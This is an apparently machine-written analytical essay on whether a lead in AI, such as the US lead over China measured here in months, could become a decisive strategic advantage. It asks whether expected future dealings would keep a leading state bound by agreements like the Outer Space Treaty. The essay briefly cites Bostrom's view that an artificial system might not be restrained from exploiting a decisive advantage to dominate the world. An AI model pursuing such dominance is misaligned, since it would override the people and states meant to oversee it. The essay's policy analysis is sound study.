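# The durability of an AI-driven lead and the shadow of the future

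## What is a decisive AI lead, and what is the shadow of the future?

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the margin by which one state or bloc of allied states (the leader) is ahead of its nearest rival (the follower) in building and using AI systems. A large enough lead might let the leader break its agreements without anyone being able to punish it at the time. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the shadow of the future is the influence of expected later dealings on what a party does today. A state that could cheat freely this year may still hold back if it expects to meet the same states again in ten years, when it is weaker and they are stronger.

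How much this restrains a leader depends on how long the lead lasts and whether the leader can make it last. The word "lead" is ambiguous, because writers on AI use it for three things that need not occur together.

### Lag, capability gap and power gap

A lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the follower's best system today matches one that the leader had nine months ago, the lag is nine months. A capability gap is how much more the leader's AI can do than the follower's at the same moment. A nine-month lag can mean a small capability gap when AI is improving slowly and a huge one when it is improving fast. A power gap is how much the leader can force others to accept. In the extreme case, the others cannot resist even if they join forces.

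*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a lag in AI progress can become a decisive gap in power. The essay grants that AI progress may be gradual and spread over many projects, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. It compares power to Elo ratings in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guesses that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the whole world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. So a thirty-year lead would have been enough for conquest in the industrial era, and at 10 to 100 times the speed, the same progress would take between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project gets that far ahead at 30% or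 more.

The ratings are guesses, as Kokotajlo says, and the result depends heavily on the assumed speed of progress. In the essay's scenario, the leading project's lead shrinks to six months, which the essay equates with 15 to 150 industrial-era years. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and the essay's higher figures would require another threefold speedup by then. Thirty years is well inside the 5-to-50-year range, so a six-month lead could be decisive or far too short.

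Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, infers military power directly from a lead in time. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, he argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. But the most likely followers in AI could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq could not do in 1991. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, collects the objections: a new weapon may need physical experiments and a great deal of energy as well as intelligence, armed forces may struggle to integrate it, and the victim may still manage to launch a few missiles. To escape that retaliation, the leader would have to take away the follower's will or ability to order a strike, destroy the missiles before launch,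 or protect its own population from them. A state that can do none of these things can still be deterred, even if its AI is far better.

### Having a decisive advantage and keeping it

The usual term for an extreme power gap is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. How much superiority that takes depends on the rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, and may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

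The part about future attacks matters because a state could be able to dominate the world this year but not in twenty years. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. He wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, and that a singleton might then be stable forever if surveillance and similar technologies developed in the right way. These are claims about what could happen, and they do not imply that every decisive lead is permanent.

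The definition that pimpale prefers comes close to requiring that a decisive strategic advantage last. An actor has such an advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt every rival's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. An advantage that later lapsed would then never have been decisive. Bostrom's wording leaves open whether the advantage lasts, which makes it more useful for asking how a leader would behave. It also separates the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it.

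The early Cold War shows why willingness should be treated separately. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and both sides knew that the Soviet programme was on its way. Several senior officers argued for a preventive war, but pimpale recounts that the idea never got past a strategy exercise and that President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely number of dead. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop people from exploiting such an advantage, including their dislike of staking everything on one gamble, would not stop an artificial system. They would presumably still influence a human-led government that has AI.

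Lock-in means turning a temporary lead into a position that rivals can no longer overturn, and informed people disagree about whether AI makes it possible. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argued in January 2025 that a world in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful models might not last. But because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, he added, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The political scientist Robert Gilpin held nearly the opposite view about leading powers in general. *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (Wohlforth, 2014) summarises his argument that no state can expect to lock in a favourable share of the world's capabilities, because dominance itself causes capabilities to drift to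 others. Gilpin was writing in 1981 about powers that had no technology able to help design its own successors, so the disagreement depends on whether AI is different enough to break the pattern.

### The realist claim, and a treaty to try it on

Realists in international relations explain what states do mainly by power and interest. In its bluntest form, their view is that an agreement lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it, because a state stops complying once it can no longer be made to.

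Hans Morgenthau, one of the founders of the school, put it more carefully. According to E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law*, he reasoned that because the world has no central government, international law exists because of the interests of states and the distribution of power between them. He concluded that there is no international law where states have neither common interests nor a balance of power. On this account, law fails when both are missing, so an agreement could outlive the balance of power if the parties still have a common interest in it.

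The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred states have joined, is a good test case. Its second article bans national appropriation of the Moon, the asteroids and the rest of outer space, whether by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. No court or police force enforces the ban, and for most of the treaty's history states have given up very little by obeying it, because nobody could do much with an asteroid. Suppose that one state's AI designs and runs spacecraft, mines and factories so much better than anyone else's that the state could claim the best sites on the Moon and the richest asteroids unopposed. Bostrom's 2005 essay includes this kind of appropriation among the dangers of a decisive technological advantage, which a single state could use to take enormous amounts of resources.

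The leader in this example does not need a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. Its rivals may have nuclear missiles that would survive any attack, but they would still have to decide whether to risk nuclear war over a lunar crater. A power gap in one field is enough to break a rule in that field. On a simple realist account, the ban would lapse as soon as such a gap appeared. The follower would certainly want to keep the ban, so whether the ban survives depends on whether the leader also has an interest in keeping it.

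### How later dealings can support an agreement

The shadow of the future is the best-known account of where such an interest could come from. Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the opening essay of a 1985 collection, asked why states with no authority above them cooperate in some cases and not in others. Oye's hardest case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Applied to the ban on appropriation, with two states of equal strength, it has four payoffs:

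- T, the temptation: what a state gets by breaking the ban while the other keeps it.
- R, the reward: what each gets if both keep it.
- P, the punishment: what each gets if both break it and grab what they can.
- S, the sucker's payoff: what a state gets by keeping the ban while the other breaks it.

The order is T > R > P > S. If the two states play only once, both break the ban and end up with P, though both could have had R.

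Repetition changes the calculation. Players who do not know when the game will end have a reason to build cooperation on reciprocity, as Axelrod (2000) explains, and this works "even among egoists". Axelrod's example of a reciprocating strategy is Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever the other player did last. A harsher strategy makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose each state keeps the ban as long as the other has kept it, and after a single breach never keeps it again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a state puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Keeping the ban for ever is worth

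R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

Breaking it now brings T once and P in every later period, which is worth

T + δP/(1−δ).

Keeping the ban is at least as good when R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The top of the fraction is what a breach gains today. The bottom is how far the cheat's payoff falls once the other side starts breaking the ban as well. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state with δ = 0.8 compares 15 for keeping the ban with 9 for breaking it, and keeps it. At δ = 0.4 the totals are 5 and about 5.7, and it breaks the ban. (Tit for Tat forgives, and a cheat can exploit this by breaking the ban every other round. If S = 0, deterring that takes a δ of at least two thirds.)

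The payoffs matter as much as patience does. If the prize for a breach rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. If the free-for-all becomes less painful, so that P rises from 1 to 2.5, the threshold rises to 0.8. And if a state does at least as well in the free-for-all as under the ban, no δ below 1 will keep it from breaching the ban. Oye calls that situation Deadlock and says that talk of cooperation loses its meaning there. An unopposed AI leader seems close to Deadlock, because it would win the free-for-all over asteroids. It can have an interest in the ban only if it might lose the free-for-all in a later period, which is possible only in a game where the leader may fall behind.

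Oye also sets out the conditions under which a situation counts as repeated. The states must expect to go on dealing with each other, which they nearly always do. They must also care enough about the future. Here δ reflects both how much less they value later payoffs and the chance that their dealings will break off. A state that values next year at 0.9 of this year and sees an 80% chance that the game continues has a δ of 0.72. Finally, the payoffs must stay much the same from round to round, a condition that Oye considers quite restrictive. A surprise attack, when attackers have the upper hand, is close to a game played once, because it changes what everyone can do afterwards. A change in a military budget is much more like a round in a series. Claiming one asteroid resembles the budget change, but claiming so much that no rival can ever compete in space again resembles the attack.

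In the closing essay of the same collection, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane added that the shadow of the future works best when parties get quick, reliable information about what the others are doing. Oye similarly argues that reciprocity fails if states cannot recognise a breach or agree on what counts as one. The ban on appropriation already has this problem. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own the resources they extract in space, and the United States maintains that this involves no claim of sovereignty.

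### The argument in five premises

On this reasoning even an unopposed leader could have cause to leave the asteroids alone. The argument needs five premises.

1. The lead will probably end. This depends on how far ahead the leader is, how rivals catch up, and whether a lead can widen by itself.
2. The leader believes that it will end. A government that expects to stay in front for good has nothing to fear from a later scramble, even if it is wrong. Forecasts of how long a lead would last show what a well-informed government could expect.
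3. Once behind, the former leader will need the rule's protection. The new leader could otherwise claim whatever is left, or take over what the old one had claimed. How much this is worth in advance is the core of the question why a leader that expects rivals to overtake it would keep an agreement.
4. Breaking the rule now makes that protection less likely. The follower might respect the ban later, or ignore it, whatever the leader does today. The same question tests this premise in theory, and the conduct of earlier leading powers tests it against history.
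5. The leader cannot use its lead to prevent its own decline. If it can, by force or by seizing what its rivals need, the expected decline may become a reason to break the agreement, and the question is when. An agreement to pause AI is an especially hard case, because there the rule governs the lead itself.

If all five premises hold, the leader has a reason to keep the ban, but it may not be sufficient. The asteroids are available now and the protection comes later, perhaps by decades, so a leader with a low enough δ could accept every premise and still take the asteroids.

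## How far ahead is the leader, and how do rivals catch up?

In late 2026 the United States leads in AI and China follows. Most published measurements put the best Chinese models between two and eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ partly because the gap really varies between fields and partly because people measure the same model in different ways.

### The gap in late 2026

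Most of the measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone download and run it, while a company with a closed model only sells access over the internet. Chinese companies publish most of their best models and American companies keep most of theirs closed, so analysts often use the lag between open and closed models to estimate the lag between the two countries.

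*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure. It takes each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the lag between countries.

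This kind of lag shrinks when the follower releases something, then grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. But as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, when the lag was 52 days.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages out these swings. On its general index, the best open models of early 2026 were four months behind on average. The capability gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in cybersecurity is longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put it at six to seven months. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put it at four to seven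 months. According to Import AI (2026), AISI ran 70 tests of narrow skills and matched each open model with the closed model nearest to it in performance. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came closest to a Claude model that was 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat longer on tasks that involve carrying out a long attack on a simulated network.

The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. It used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and test items as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the model's chance of getting it right is

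p = 1/(1 + e^(b−θ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests to give each model a single ability score. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time when DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived two and a half months later, in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding. A week after the launch, the British and American government AI institutes published a joint test of its hacking skills. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in a web browser's code. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On a simulated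 company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes did not express the gap in months.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind in performance, the smallest gap on record. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that American restrictions may push Chinese models up to nine months behind. That warning is about a possible future lag, so it does not contradict the measured 3% gap.

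### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags depend heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek published its own results, CAISI and AISI ran their own tests, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that plots the lag of each record-setting open model, used the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | Tests | Closest earlier American models | Lag |
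|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own report | Chosen by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Up to 7 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, some tests not public | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek's model did badly. The difference more likely arises because developers can tune a model to tests they know, either on purpose or by accident when the questions leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 sets of tests. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are the better guide for a government that wants to know how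 a rival's AI would handle an unfamiliar task.

A gap in scores also does not translate directly into a lead in time. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 got 96% right in CAISI's tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90%. On rewriting a program in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. Scores on the science test are already close to the maximum, so even a much better model could gain only a few points. Saying that China is 3% behind therefore depends on how many of the tests are close to their ceiling.

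Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example of a score gap and a lag moving by different amounts. At launch it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below the best closed model. Six weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it trailed by 11 to 12 points. The score gap had roughly quadrupled while the lag had not quite doubled, from 52 days to 93. Some of the swing may come from the index itself, since Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions. (Raschka used a separate index, built for comparisons over time, for that reason.)

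All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, argued that the gap between the countries may be widening because American companies have many models they have not released. If an American company used its best model internally for three months before selling it, and its Chinese rival released its own immediately, a public lag of three months would mean a real lag of six. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but Tang argued that they have released much more of their best work.

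### The trend since 2023

In 2023 open models were far behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared Llama 2, which Meta released that July, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests. It scaled the scores so that the best result of the period was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama 2 averaged 39.9. According to SemiAnalysis, open models needed another year to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 the Chinese open model DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, which was seven months old.

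After that, the measures diverge. On the Intelligence Index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Raschka's series starts much lower, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, then rises to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and falls to 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap in January 2025, when Raschka's series has one of its larger values. Epoch AI put the lag at three months in October 2025 and at an average of four months for early 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026.

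The lag seems to have fallen a great deal between 2023 and early 2025. Since then it has moved up and down, with no trend that appears in every measure.

None of the series shows the follower in front for any length of time. CAISI has found Chinese models behind each time it tested them, starting with its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 and its test of Kimi K2 Thinking that November. This matters because a leader's reason to keep its agreements depends on whether it will later become the weaker party. If a rival always stays four months behind, it matches each of the leader's advantages within months but never becomes the stronger party. A short lag makes overtaking easier, since one failed project by the leader or one discovery by the rival could be enough, but it is not evidence that overtaking will happen.

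### Published ideas and moving staff

How likely a follower is to overtake the leader depends on how it keeps up. tilmanr and Schaeffer's *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026) attributes Chinese capability partly to domestic chips, talent and data, and partly to what China gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models as research assistants. A follower that relies on its own resources could continue past the leader, while one that relies on the leader's work may have to stop close behind.

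Published research is the oldest way for rivals to catch up. Papers describe how to arrange a model's layers, how to prepare training data and which training methods work. People who move between laboratories bring more knowledge, because they also know what failed and which of many possible settings are worth trying. A rival that learns from both still has to get chips and data some other way.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower that learned every new method could match the leader's performance from a year ago with about a third of the compute the leader had used.

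It is less clear how much of this knowledge reaches China through people. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Chinese companies also develop new methods themselves. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's jump in performance to its own changes to the model's architecture and training. American laboratories can learn from such work too.

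The leader can respond by keeping research secret, and its companies already publish much less about their best models than they did a few years ago. It can also screen staff or restrict who may work on advanced AI. These measures slow the leader's own research, which depends on open discussion and on scientists from abroad. Foreign researchers who feel unwelcome and go home also take what they know with them.

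### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This reproduces a good part of the stronger model's behaviour without repeating the work that produced it. The company does not get the stronger model's weights, and copying its answers offers no obvious way to surpass it. The company's own model may also learn little about tasks that the stronger model refuses. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at building cyberattacks. The reason could be that safeguards against such requests in the public versions of American models leave few good answers to copy.

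In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Next Web reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among them. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cited analysts who thought that distillation explained only part of the narrowing gap and that Chinese companies had also become more efficient. Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. The resulting story, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one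 factor among several.

If distillation were the main reason Chinese companies keep up, blocking it should slow them down. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences during 2026, and this may have had some effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation.

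The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues by contrast that the success of Kimi K3.1 Pro refutes the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, since the model appeared in October with the defences already in place. Its success does show that distillation doesn't explain everything, but Moonshot could have trained on answers collected earlier, and it could also distil other companies' models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reported that the company switched to those models once OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. Distillation probably saves Chinese companies substantial time, but nobody has shown how many months.

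Moonshot's switch also shows that blocking distillation works only if every company with a strong model does it. Companies can check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns of use and hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. These measures inconvenience honest customers and reduce sales. The surest protection is to sell no access to the best model, but that means giving up the revenue that pays for the next one.

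### Theft of weights

A rival that copies the leader's weights has its model, so a successful theft would remove the lag in a single day. It could also include models the leader has never released. The files are not especially large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

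A rival that stole a model would still lack the training data, the code and the staff who know how to build the next version. Unless it could improve the model on its own, it would immediately start falling further behind again. It would also need chips to run the model. Just holding one copy of a model of Kimi's size in memory takes about 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and a state that wanted AI to do the work of a million people would need many copies.

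Espionage is the hardest way of catching up to estimate, because skilled thieves leave no trace and companies that discover a theft have reasons to keep quiet. tilmanr and Schaeffer list it among the sources of Chinese capability, but they say distillation deserves the most attention because its influence may be large and it is relatively easy to fix.

The best-known scheme for defending model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation defined five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and they thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. High security means that few people can access the weights and that the computers holding them are largely cut off from other networks. This slows researchers who experiment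 with the model and makes it harder to serve millions of paying customers.

A leader thinking about its agreements has reason to consider theft separately from distillation and published research, which wear a lead down gradually and visibly. A theft could end the lead overnight, perhaps without the leader knowing.

### Open release

When a company publishes its model's weights, rivals can run the model, adapt it and build on it without having to steal it. They usually do not get the training data or the full method, and the developer decides when to release the weights.

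In 2023 and 2024 the best open models came from Meta, and any Chinese company could build on them. Now the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, so the best Chinese company would gain little from it. Open release now mostly spreads Chinese models to everyone else, including third countries that could not have built anything similar. This narrows the gap between the leader and the rest of the world even when the gap between the two front-runners stays the same.

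American companies can limit what they give away by keeping their best models closed, as most of them do, but they lose influence by doing so. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek was already contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Closed models have a commercial advantage, however. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that companies which run their own models can train them directly on users' feedback, and that whether open models keep up in the long run depends more on economics than on ability. If so, their ability to keep up depends largely on whether the companies that give them away can earn enough to train the next generation.

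### The follower's own compute

Compute determines what a follower can do with the knowledge it has, whereas the other routes carry knowledge from the leader to the follower. A company with the right methods but too few chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users. Enough chips could in principle let a company overtake the leader without copying anyone.

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies have partly got round this by renting American chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to end this. It requires a licence to supply American chips to any data centre outside the United States that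 provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 on 2,048 slightly weaker chips, and models have grown a great deal since.

People familiar with the companies expect the rule to delay new models. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027, and that the interval between Moonshot's major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. If each major Moonshot model still appeared two months behind the best closed model, and the company released nothing in between, a one-year interval would raise its lag just before a new model from about eight months to about fourteen. China's lag would grow by less, because other Chinese companies release models in the meantime.

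Predictions of this kind have failed before. A week before Kimi K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Kimi K3, made by a company with about 300 employees, turned out to be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, though not with the best American models. Something similar had happened in early 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap and competitive models appeared within weeks of a new American rule on worldwide access to AI chips. Just afterwards, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) set out to stress-test the assumptions behind American AI policy.

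A shortage of chips may push companies to make their models more efficient, since smaller models need fewer chips to run. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times its size.

Chip controls reduce the leader's sales and give Chinese buyers a strong reason to finance Chinese chipmakers, which could make the controls less effective over time. The controls also hurt other countries. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, though the rule may not be the cause.

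### The durable lead assumption

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that AI abilities spread too quickly for a country to gain a durable lead by dropping safety rules. Governments that want to stay ahead in AI often assume that their lead will last, but Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gives up its safety oversight therefore accepts a lasting loss for an advantage of a few months.

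The fall from 9% to 2% is a change in scores, and it does not show that the lag in time fell by as much or that China was about to overtake. But Abiri's argument requires only that the benefits of being ahead are short-lived, and a lag of two to eight months supports that if the leader cannot do anything decisive in a few months.

One argument in late 2026 is that the lead was short because the United States did too little to protect it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the American government and American AI companies are now clamping down together on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. If Chinese developers kept up mainly by renting American chips and distilling American models, losing access to both should widen the gap.

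So far this reply rests on delays and on what unnamed insiders expect. The rule on foreign data centres was two weeks old when Raschka took the December measurement, and the most recent Chinese flagship had appeared only 52 days behind. The lag has grown since, as it always does between releases. The case will be much stronger if GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next major model are released late and are further behind.

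A lead that depends on chip controls lasts only as long as the controls do, and they work only if foreign data centres comply and the follower remains unable to make good chips. Blocking distillation requires the cooperation of every American company with a strong model. Even if both policies worked, Abiri would still be right about deregulation. Neither policy involves dropping safety rules, so their success would not show that deregulation produces a durable lead.

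### What the data cannot show about AI that does research

The figures above all come from a period in which people still directed most AI research. If AI takes over that work, the same lag in months could mean a much larger gap in capability. On Epoch AI's index, a three-month lag came with a gap of 7 points in 2025, and a four-month lag with a gap of 8 points in early 2026, so each month of lag corresponded to roughly two points. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would mean a gap of about 80 points, or ten times the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The record of the lag since 2023 doesn't show whether AI can speed up its own development by that much.

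The record also cannot show how the follower would fare if the leader behaved differently. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that for anyone who wants American companies to slow down, today's lag matters less than the lag that would follow a slowdown. Homegrown Chinese progress would continue, while progress that comes from American models would presumably slow with them. Current measurements do not separate these two sources of progress.

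The ways rivals catch up may change as well. A company whose AI is very good at research might make more money by using it to build the next model than by selling access to it. If the company kept the model to itself, rivals would have no outputs to distil and probably no papers to read. They would have to rely on espionage, their own ideas and their own chips. Chips would matter more than they do now, because they would limit how many artificial researchers each side could run.

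The public measurements would stop working at the same time, because they all depend on outsiders being able to use both sides' best models. Once those models stay inside the laboratories, each government would have to rely on its intelligence services to know how far ahead or behind it is, and a leader could be close to losing its lead and still believe it was years ahead.

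## Can a lead widen by itself?

A six-month lag can leave the leader slightly stronger than the follower or far stronger, depending on how fast both are growing. If both follow the same growth path, with output doubling every D months, and the follower is L months behind, the leader's output is 2^(L/D) times the follower's.

| Output doubles every | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's, with a six-month lag |
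|---|---|
| 30 years (roughly the recent rate) | 1.01 |
| 4 years | 1.09 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |
| Never (both at a technological ceiling) | 1 |

At a ratio of 1.4, a follower with a few allies can match the leader. At 64 it would have little hope in a conventional war, though nuclear weapons might still protect it. If the leader then reaches the limits of what technology allows and stops growing, a follower that still doubles every month halves the ratio each month, from 64 to 32 to 16, and draws level after six months. (This assumes that both have the same land, energy and materials.)

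The yearly doubling comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), which estimates how fast an economy could grow with artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and assumes it could also control robots. Binder calculated the fastest rate at which an economy could expand if it also built its own workers, using American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Such an economy could double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy cannot do this because new factories would have nobody to staff them. If production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

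Reaching that rate would take a while because the world has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. A six-month lag would matter little in that early period.

The calculation also holds technology at its 2017 level, so growth is fast but steady. If two economies both double every year, the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio keeps widening only if the lag grows or growth keeps speeding up.

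### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In a 2019 essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo confused a widening gap between projects with a lasting time lag. Kokotajlo's correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), uses a simple model in which research projects find new ideas faster the more ideas they already have. If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its advantage in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

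The lag shrinks if most new ideas are public. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and a rival finds 100 a year, so it needs three years to discover them. If public research then makes everyone ten times as productive, the rival needs less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that this makes a decisive advantage harder to gain whenever many projects contribute to progress, but still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one.

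The 300 ideas remain just as useful when the lag shrinks. A reader suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that a model built that way would probably be better. The correction therefore weakens the 2019 conclusion less than it first appears to, but it does remove the essay's reason for expecting a lead of a few years to last through the takeoff.

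### Growth that speeds up as an economy grows

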